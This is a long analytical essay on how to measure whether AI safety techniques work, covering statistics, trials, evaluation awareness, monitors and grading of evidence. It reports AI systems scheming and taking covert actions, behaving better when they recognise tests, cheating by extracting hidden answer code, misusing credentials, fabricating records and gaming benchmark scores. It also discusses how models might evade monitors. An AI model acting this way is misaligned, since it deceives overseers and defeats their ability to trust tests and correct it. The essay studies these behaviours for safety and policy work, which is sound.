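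Measuring an improvement takes more trials than bounding a rate of the same size. The standard approximation for the number in each arm (with the technique and without) is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. To detect a fall from one failure in 10,000 to one in 20,000, the tester needs about 470,000 trials per arm. All that work would yield roughly 47 failures in one arm and 24 in the other.

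Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes only about 200 trials per arm, which is a large part of why testers use prompts chosen to provoke failures. This is sensible, but the result measures the technique's effect on those prompts, and estimating the harm prevented requires knowing how often people send similar ones.

Filters are easier to test than techniques that change the model, because a tester can store a chatbot's answers and check which ones the filter would have stopped. The 470,000 answers from the unfiltered arm would contain about 47 harmful ones. If the filter stops half of those, they are enough to estimate its catch rate to within about 14 percentage points without a second arm. Adversarial training changes the answers, so the tester has to run the model both with and without it.

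### When trials are not independent

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Repeating prompts undermines independence. Three million trials might consist of 3,000 prompts run 1,000 times each. If failure depends mostly on the prompt, these are closer to 3,000 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is nearer one in 1,000 than one in a million. Paraphrases of the same question cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

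Failures in real use also come in clusters. When somebody posts a working jailbreak online, thousands of people may try it the same day. Attackers who adapt to the filter make this problem worse, for reasons related to how long a result lasts.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, tried to predict rare harmful behavior from small tests. They note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A pass-or-fail count can also miss that a prompt the model nearly always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in many attempts. So they estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt, took the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, fitted a line showing how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts,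 and extended the line to much larger numbers.

One method uses 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000. Its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 34% of all its worst-prompt forecasts were too low. That accuracy is useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but less useful to an insurer, for whom a factor of ten is the difference between $10,000 and $100,000 in expected claims. The method also assumes that test prompts and live prompts come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt.

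*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success with 309 harmful questions, each in 25 paraphrases. Estimates from a random 30% of the resulting 7,725 prompts reliably predicted the risk on the other 70%. But a random split presumably put paraphrases of the same question on both sides, so the result is better evidence that the method can forecast risk for new wordings of known questions than for new questions.

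### A randomised trial of laboratory work

Benchmarks of dangerous knowledge are surrogates for what people can actually do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured laboratory performance directly in 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models.

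The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The primary outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the study ended but before they knew who was in which group, and they disclosed the change.

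Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was too small for its chosen outcome. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, which would have given 90% power, but the tasks proved far harder than expected. At the success rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

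There were signs of some benefit on less demanding outcomes. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

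Zhang and colleagues tested many of the same models as the laboratory experiment, but on eight sets of biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The ratios from the two experiments measure different things, and Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, but their result would have been a poor forecast of the laboratory one. Treating a model's score on written biology questions as a measure of harm is likely to overstate both the danger and the value of a safeguard that lowers the score.

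Hong and colleagues did not measure harm itself. They supplied the materials and a working laboratory, split the work into separate tasks, and used models from mid-2025, so the result provides little evidence about what a determined person could do with a newer system.

### What a trial of a safeguard would look like

Hong and colleagues studied the risk from models running without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous biology requests. They did not test a safety technique, but adding a third group with the classifiers switched on would let the same design do so. The difference in results between the groups with and without classifiers would be the safeguard's effect. The internet-only group would show the limit of that effect, since a filter cannot remove help that the model never gave.

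The 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues would have been poorly suited to testing a safeguard. It found no clear benefit from language models on the primary outcome, so there was no measurable gain for a safeguard to remove. Suppose that language models do raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12%, and that a safeguard removes the whole gain. Detecting this with 80% power would take about 450 people per group, or 1,350 for three groups, nearly nine times as many as the trial recruited.

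Researchers could save money by counting completed steps instead of completed workflows, because each participant would provide more information. However, steps are a surrogate outcome, and a safeguard that slows people down at step three may not stop them from finishing. A longer trial would raise the completion rate by giving participants more time, and it would still measure completed workflows, but it would need more laboratory months.

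The trial's designers would also have to decide which other language models participants could use. Hong and colleagues blocked every model except those of three companies. A safeguard trial that did the same and put classifiers on all three companies' models would measure the effect of every developer adopting the safeguard, which is close to what a regulator considering a general requirement needs to know. If participants could also use unprotected models from other companies, the trial would measure the effect of one developer adopting the safeguard alone, which is what a developer deciding whether to adopt it needs to know.

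Finally, the trial needs to measure how much the classifiers hinder legitimate work. The researchers could run the same classifiers for a group of working biologists and count the blocked requests and lost hours.

### Watching a technique in use

Few deployers will run a laboratory trial, but many could learn something about a technique's effect from the way they introduce it. Tests before release are not enough, partly because test environments can differ materially from the real world (*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site).

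In a staged rollout, the deployer gives the filter to some customers before others and compares the two groups over the same weeks. If the deployer picks the first customers at random, this is a randomised trial at almost no extra cost. But deployers rarely have a reason to choose at random. They may start with the customers who complain least or those who have had the most trouble, and either choice biases the comparison.

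Randomising by message would also give misleading results, because a user whose request the filter blocks can send it again and get through when the second attempt isn't filtered. Randomising by account is better, but it still fails when people share attacks. If users with the filter discover a way round the model's own refusals and pass it on, the failure rate rises in the comparison group too, and the filter looks more effective than it is.

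Most deployers will have only a before-and-after comparison of incident counts, which is easy to do and easy to misread. The main confounders are:

- **Timing.** Firms tend to buy a filter after a bad month. A chatbot that averages 10 complaints a month, and happened to get 18 in March, will probably get about 10 in April even if the new filter does nothing, and the seller can report a 44% fall.
- **Other changes.** The deployer may have replaced the underlying model or rewritten its instructions in the same week.
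- **Use.** Complaints can halve because the number of conversations halved, so the count needs a denominator.
- **Detection.** A filter keeps a log, and a firm with a log finds incidents that it used to miss. A good filter can therefore make the recorded number go up.

Voluntary reports are an especially unreliable measure of how often harm occurs. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglaries. If 99% of a population report that they have had none, burglary is probably rare, but the same report from only 10% is much weaker evidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes similar guidance from drug regulators, which advises companies not to use spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. An AI deployer that has received no complaints about its chatbot should be at least as careful, since many customers who get a wrong answer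 never find out that it was wrong.

Comparison groups help with most of these confounders. A study of the inhaled painkiller methoxyflurane, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, planned to follow 1,250 patients after the drug's approval. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected some liver problems regardless of the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size from the same period and planned for another 10,000 patients from a different period. A deployer could likewise compare its filtered chatbot with similar unfiltered ones over the same months, and with its own earlier records. The first comparison accounts for changes that affect every chatbot, such as a newly published jailbreak. Neither can separate the filter's effect from that of another change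 the firm made at the same time, such as retraining its staff.

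## Why a measured result may not last

Even if a deployer measures a filter's effect with a proper comparison group and enough trials, the figure can be wrong six months later. Attackers may learn to get round the filter. The deployer may update the model behind the chatbot, or start using the chatbot for a new task or in a new language. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved differently, in which case the figure was a poor guide to real use from the start.

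### What a fixed test set can certify

Suppose the filter stops 950 of 1,000 stored harmful answers in a certifier's test, and the certifier issues a certificate for 95%. The certificate is accurate for those answers and that version of the filter, but a buyer will want to use it to predict how well the filter will work next year.

It may be reasonable to expect a measured result to last when nobody intends the harm. The Air Canada customer wasn't trying to trick the chatbot, and next year's customers will probably ask much the same questions. That expectation is weaker for deliberate attackers. Yang notes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) that defences that passed fixed tests have failed under adaptive testing, in which the tester changes approach in response to the defence. A score from a fixed test set is therefore closer to a best case against attackers.

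Developers also get to know a fixed test. Yang studied 174 rules that screen the actions an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before they run. On 630 cases written by the rules' own developers, the rules missed 6.1% of the actions they should have blocked. But the developers had added a rule whenever one of those cases exposed a gap, and had kept the case in the set. On 189 outside cases, which covered areas the rules did not target, the rules missed 52.9%, even though nobody was attacking them. A certificate based on the developers' own cases would have understated the miss rate in the new setting almost ninefold.

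A new setting can be as simple as a longer conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Someone who is refused at first may get a harmful answer after reframing the request several times, and a certifier who tests one question at a time would not see this.

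The system can also change without the deployer's knowledge. Yang requested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges in the study, but for 50 of 112 batches the service supplied Claude Opus 4.8. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field in each call's record. A deployer that didn't keep those records would have kept relying on a test of a different model.

### Training models not to deceive

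OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, produced a well-documented example of a good test result that is hard to interpret. They wanted to reduce scheming, which means pretending to be aligned with human aims while secretly pursuing others. Current models rarely scheme in a sustained way, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the results.

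The researchers started with OpenAI's released models o3 and o4-mini. They gave the models a short set of principles, the first of which bans covert actions and strategic deception, and collected responses in which a model both reasoned from the principles and behaved honestly. They trained the models on those responses with the principles removed from the prompt. Then they used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and judged only the models' actions to avoid teaching them to write reassuring reasoning.

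In many of the training tasks, a model could finish only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to stop and report the problem. Other tasks looked almost identical but had an honest solution, so the models would not learn to refuse everything. For the final tests, different researchers built more than 180 environments with a much wider range of deceptive behaviour.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
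|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in chats that resemble real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |
| o3 runs whose reasoning mentions a test of honesty or alignment | about 2% | about 5% |

The last row comes from Hobbhahn (2025), *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk by one of the Apollo researchers. The researchers read the models' reasoning by hand and counted only unambiguous cases of deception. Hobbhahn estimated that a looser count might double the covert-action figures, which would leave the size of the improvement about the same.

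Covert actions in constructed environments fell about thirtyfold, but deception in realistic chats only roughly halved, to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that it measured the two in different ways and does not fully understand the gap. One possible reason is that the models recognised the constructed environments as tests. The 14.2% is the more relevant figure for a buyer who wants to know how often a chatbot would mislead customers.

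### Why honesty and test recognition are hard to separate

The training could have taught the models not to deceive anyone, or only to avoid deceiving people who seem to be testing them. In either case, the models would get full marks in training and show the same low rate of deception in a test. Their behavior would differ only in real use, where a failure does harm.

The researchers tried to measure the role of evaluation awareness by editing the models' written reasoning. When they removed passages about a possible test and let the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Recognising a test therefore reduces covert actions in these environments but doesn't eliminate them.

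Stated test awareness in o3 rose by about three percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6 points. Even if every additional aware run would otherwise have included covert actions, the rise in awareness would account for less than a quarter of the thirtyfold fall. Hobbhahn also thinks awareness very likely cannot explain all of it. But the calculation above covers only awareness that the model writes down, which the researchers counted conservatively. If the models often recognised tests without mentioning it, awareness could explain much more of the fall.

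Awareness of being tested is also rising for reasons unrelated to safety training. In a separate OpenAI training run aimed at general ability, stated awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. A developer that repeats the anti-scheming tests on its next model, in the same environments, could therefore get results that are harder to interpret.

The study also tested how an anti-scheming model behaved after further training in coding, which used more than 100 times as much computation as the anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the rate of nearly 9% before anti-scheming training. However, a certificate issued before the coding training would have understated the new rate by a factor of almost three.

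### What researchers have learned since

Work in 2026 has made it clearer that models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from an ordinary user. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the three large developers did best in its family. However, a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks.

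Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to find out whether it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. A simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary chats using the models' internal activity, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a test of honesty showed no sign of awareness. The internal activity was also almost no help in predicting which responses would mention a test. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator who declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Regulators need to allow for that outcome, because evaluators who are required to give a score will give one even if it is meaningless.

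Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on open models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. A blog post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports a larger effect in one model on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. One line telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate, Fable 5.1's, only from 57% to 53%. The author calls this work, which took a couple of days and covered one task, very tentative. If the result holds up, a tester who had found that Fable 5.1 behaved much the same either way would have been wrong to assume the same of Fable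 5.2.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how well six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

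The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it wrongly inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in another model, which complied with requests far more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety. OpenAI's researchers caution that they matched tests to real cases only roughly and that six models is a small sample. Still, the result means that evaluators can't fix the problem by lowering every safety score by a standard amount.

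### When the scoring rule decides the result

A model that recognises a test may also exploit it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, encountered this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

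| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The estimate from the same runs therefore ranges from about a day and a half of work to more than six 40-hour weeks. None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as success credits the model for a trick that would not help with a real job. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to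 conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Scoring rules can also change the result of a safeguard test. Some of the AI judges in Yang's study sent doubtful actions to a human instead of blocking them. Five of the study's conclusions reversed when Yang switched between counting these referrals as catches and as misses, and counting them as catches always favoured the judge that referred the most actions. The right choice depends on whether the deployer has someone available to review those actions. An evidence standard should set the scoring rules before the test and, where the right rule is unclear, require results under each option.

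METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's fairly open misbehaviour. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to evade detection.

### Why two safeguards may be worth little more than one

Developers often use several imperfect safeguards at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that this is better than relying on a single technique, since none is dependable enough alone. The benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same cases.

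Suppose an output filter and a separate monitor each miss 1% of harmful answers. If their failures are independent, the monitor misses 1% of the answers that got past the filter, so together they miss 1% × 1% = 0.01%, or 100 out of a million. If they tend to miss the same answers, and the monitor misses half of those that got past the filter, together they miss 1% × 50% = 0.5%, or 5,000 out of a million. Testing the filter and the monitor separately would give the same scores in both cases.

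Yang measured this with 560 actions that the safeguards should have stopped. Two AI judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, so each judge missed about half of what the other missed, as in the unfavourable example. Combining one of the judges with the rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. The rules match patterns in text while the judges interpret it, so it makes sense that they miss different cases.

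*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment, predating today's language models, in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. It also cites a recent study of code from different AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

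A good score for a safeguard tested alone is weak evidence of what it adds to other safeguards. Yang found that extending a set of rules cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the extra rules caught nothing that three AI judges together had missed. A regulator that required the extra rules because of the lower miss rate would have added costs for every firm already using those judges without preventing any harm.

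Certifiers should test the whole stack of safeguards together. A fairly small test can show which of the two examples applies. With a joint miss rate of 0.5%, 1,000 harmful answers would produce about five failures, while at 0.01% there would most likely be none. Proving that the rate is as low as 0.01% would take about 30,000 answers without a failure. Testing also reveals little about when a strong safeguard fails, because it almost never fails in a test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem.

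Even a good joint result may not last. If the filter and the monitor run on the same underlying model, one update can weaken both. Yang's cases also involved no adaptive attacker, and an attacker who looks for the cases that every safeguard misses will find them more often than they would occur by chance.

### Keeping a result current

A certificate can state the conditions under which it is valid, such as the model version, the filter's settings, the languages and the tools the chatbot can use. It then lapses when one of them changes, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. These conditions are easy to write into a certificate, but the deployer has to record which version handled each request. A firm might also put off a useful security update to keep its certificate. If someone finds a new attack and the system hasn't changed, the certificate stays valid.

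An expiry date covers results that go out of date even though the system hasn't changed, because the certificate lapses anyway. The cost is predictable, so the rule is easy to write into a law or an insurance policy. Choosing the date is harder. A year may be fine for a filter that catches mistaken refunds but much too long for one that faces organised attackers. A single period short enough for the second filter would make owners of the first pay for tests they don't need.

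Retesting after each update follows the actual changes more closely, but the work grows with the number of updates. If each test takes three million trials, a deployer that updates monthly needs 36 million a year. With one false flag per 1,000 answers, people would have about 36,000 false flags to check each year, which would take 1,200 hours at two minutes each. A small test after minor updates and a full one after major updates would take less work, but the small test would catch only large declines, and somebody would have to decide which updates are major. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviews after new releases and serious incidents, with periodic assessments for things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture. Some private standards require a retest every quarter.

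Continuous monitoring tracks the running system between tests. An article by the law firm Browne Jacobson on Mondaq lists what an insurer might want to see, including error and incident rates, how often humans override the system, and logs of what the AI did and why. Monitoring covers real use, where the models in OpenAI's study mentioned tests much less often. But the deployer has to store customers' conversations and pay people to respond to alerts, and it learns about many harms only after they have happened. Browne Jacobson also expects disputes over claims when logs have gaps or show a problem the policyholder knew about, so some firms may prefer to monitor less closely.

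Finally, an outside body can use tests that the developer has not seen and so cannot tune its product to pass. Somebody has to write and check these tests. For the outside cases in Yang's study, researchers started with 224, had a person label each one without seeing the original label, removed 31 where the labels disagreed, and kept 189 after further filtering. Only 87 of those were actions that should be blocked, so the 52.9% miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 64%. The tests also become less reliable over time. A developer that hosts the model may be able to see the questions as they arrive, and Hobbhahn warns that even realistic tests have an "expiration date" because later models will recognise them.

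OpenAI has given AI agents a large computing budget to search for failures in its models. According to Infobae, the agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that had fabricated records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) adds that the results depend on the agents' access and resources, and do not show how common the problems are in real use. An insurer could reasonably refuse to cover a system until its developer had fixed a failure found this way, but it could not use the finding to set a premium.

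## Ranking the kinds of evidence for AI safety techniques

An evidence hierarchy ranks kinds of evidence by how well each can show that a safety technique works. One successful jailbreak proves that a filter can fail, but measuring how much harm the filter prevents takes a controlled comparison. Sellers may call either kind of work "testing", so buyers and regulators need a way to tell strong evidence from weak.

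No regulator or insurer appears to have adopted a ranking of evidence for AI safety techniques. OpenAI has asked for something similar, international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. National governments would decide whether to write these standards into law, and OpenAI does not intend them as a system for licensing or approving models (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI*, 2026).

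### What each kind of evidence can show

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | What the company is prepared to claim in public | It leaves out unfavourable results |
| Fixed benchmark | Which of two versions does better on the same questions | Developers tune their products to it, and the score is only a surrogate for harm |
| Red teaming | That a particular failure is possible | Testers who find nothing may have lacked skill or time |
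| Adaptive testing by outsiders | How much effort it takes to beat the technique | The result depends on the testers' budget and access, and a new attack can overturn it |
| Independent replication | That the result does not depend on the original team | The second team may reuse the same poor benchmark |
| Blinded trial on models with planted faults | How often a method finds or removes a known fault | Planted faults may be easier to deal with than natural ones |
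| Controlled comparison in deployment | How much harm the technique prevents in real use | Serious harms are too rare to count, or users share attacks between the groups |
| Incident data | Which harms actually happen | Many incidents go unreported, and nobody knows what would have happened without the technique |
| Formal proof | That a stated property always holds, if the assumptions are true | The property is much narrower than safety |

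Blinded trials on models with planted faults are probably the least familiar of these. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose one for tools that examine a model's internal workings. Testers prepare two models that give identical answers to a chosen set of questions. One follows its developer's instructions. The other follows them only when there are signs that someone is watching. Because the answers are identical, the developer's team has to use its tools to work out which is which. In a fuller version, the team gets 100 models without knowing how many are deceptive.

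This design lets testers count mistakes because they know which models are deceptive. Suppose 50 of the 100 models are deceptive, and the team flags 40 of those and 5 of the honest ones. The tool catches 80% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If only one model in 100 is deceptive in practice, about 12 of every 13 flags would be false alarms.

The same design could test a technique meant to remove faults. Testers would plant a fault in half of the models, have the developer apply the technique to all of them, and check which still misbehave.

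Incident data can reveal problems that tests missed. In a review of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

Past incidents can also be used for comparison. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which a model had taken misaligned actions, with new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It also found that models that improved on tests built from real incidents behaved more safely once deployed. A weakness of the replay is that OpenAI knew about these incidents when it built the safeguards. For a similar reason, Yang's rules for screening agents' actions performed much better on their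 developers' own cases than on outside ones.

A formal proof covers every case, including ones that no tester has thought of. If an engineer proves that the payment software connected to a chatbot never sends a refund above $100, that limit holds whatever a customer tricks the chatbot into requesting. But the chatbot can still promise a customer $500, and Air Canada had to honour a similar promise made by its chatbot. Proofs about the models themselves are much harder. Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees of safety properties for leading AI systems in 2024.

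### An illustrative grading scheme

The scheme below is illustrative and has no official standing. It adapts the medical GRADE system, keeping its four grades from high to very low. Reviewers would grade one claim at a time, such as "adding this filter to a customer-service chatbot reduces invented refunds".

The starting grade depends on how the tester made the comparison:

- High: the tester compared the same system with and without the technique, in a laboratory test or a randomised rollout. A formal proof also starts here, but only for the property it proves.
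- Low: the tester had no such control. Before-and-after incident counts start here, as do comparisons between firms that bought a filter and firms that did not.
- Very low: the developer made a statement and supplied no data.

A benchmark test can start at the same grade as a randomised rollout, because when two runs differ only in the filter, the filter caused any difference in scores. Reviewers can then mark the evidence down if the scores have little to do with harm.

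Each of the following costs one level, or two if the problem is very serious:

- Bias: the tester stood to gain from the result, chose the scoring rule afterwards, or reported the best of many attempts.
- Inconsistency: the technique works on some models or benchmarks and not on others, and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the test used a surrogate outcome, a different model or a different language from the one that matters.
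- Imprecision: the results are compatible with an effect too small to be useful.
- Selective publication: outsiders cannot tell how many other tests the developer ran.
- Adaptation: someone could respond to the technique, and the test gave them no chance to. Attackers may look for ways round it, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

The last reason, adaptation, is new. Medicine mostly does without it because conditions such as blood clots do not adapt to treatment, although bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics. Adaptation should not lower the rating when the harm comes from honest customers asking ordinary questions, but it should lower the rating by two levels when the harm comes from determined attackers and the tester used only a fixed set of prompts.

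Independent replication has no starting grade because it repeats some other kind of test, but it can remove the mark-down for bias. Reviewers could also raise a low grade for a very large effect, as they do in medicine. If a chatbot invents about 50 refunds a week and the number drops to zero when a filter is added, few other explanations could account for the whole drop.

Suppose the seller of the imaginary filter that removes 95% of harmful answers measured that figure on a fixed set of answers, with and without the filter. The evidence starts at high. It loses one level because the seller ran the test and another because the benchmark is a surrogate, leaving it at low. If the filter is meant to stop jailbreaks, the evidence drops to very low because attackers adapt.

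### Grading Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a study that used AI agents to develop safety techniques. The agents tried to fix ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads.

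For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the new model on three to five benchmarks. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and another Claude model checked their code for shortcuts such as training on test data.

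The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method therefore gets no credit unless it improves the model on every benchmark.

The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The leading method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios to draw bad behaviour out of a model over several turns of conversation. But the gains did not generalise when the agents trained against a single benchmark. A regulator that named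 one benchmark in a rule might therefore get models that improve on that benchmark and little else.

#### The comparison with human researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the human researchers received $150 an hour.

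The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the humans could not revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best one would score about 8 points too high. An error of that size is far too small to explain the gap on deception, but it could change the result of a closer contest.

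#### What the methods cost in ability

The paper's appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. The mathematics score fell by 10 points for one failure. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

These methods passed the study's capability check because the check was loose. It rejected a method only if the confidence interval for the new score lay entirely below the interval for the original model, which at these sample sizes meant a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of the ten falls could be due to chance, but if the results were independent and falls and rises were equally likely, all ten would fall only about one time in 1,000. The results are not fully independent, since all ten tests used the same 200 prompts and some used the same model,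 but a real loss of capability still seems more likely than chance.

#### The grades

All four claims start at high because the researchers scored the methods on the same models and benchmarks.

| Claim | Marked down for | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The methods reduce the target failure in tests of open models | Bias (one level): a single team linked to Anthropic ran and scored everything | Moderate |
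| The methods preserve the model's other abilities | Imprecision (one level): the check misses falls below about 11 points. Indirectness (one level): it covers only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions | Low |
| The agents develop better methods than experienced researchers | Bias (two levels): only the agents could revise their work, and their figure is the best of many | Low |
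| The methods reduce harm in products that people use | Bias (one level). Indirectness (two levels): the outcomes are surrogates and the models are small | Very low |

The existing evidence goes against the second claim. The rating for the first claim would drop to low for jailbreaks and prompt injection, because the only opponent that could adapt was an AI auditor limited to five turns.

Selective publication is not a problem here because Chen and colleagues reported on all 1,601 methods that the agents tried, and the written descriptions work somewhat like trial registration. They also disclosed that the agents had cheated in 39 cases, mostly by re-running the same method to get a lucky score, and that none of these became a reported result. However, a Claude model checked for cheating, so the count leaves out any that Claude cannot recognise.

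*A3*, a March 2026 study by Zhang, Sleight and Benton, also found that an automated agent could reduce sycophancy and some jailbreaks. It came from the same fellowship programme, so it does little to ease the concern about bias.

Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic target. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, the agent brought the model to 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The more realistic target makes the evidence less indirect, but the agent was optimising its score on the same kind of audit that the researchers used to judge it. They also did not test whether any of the gains in the study would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

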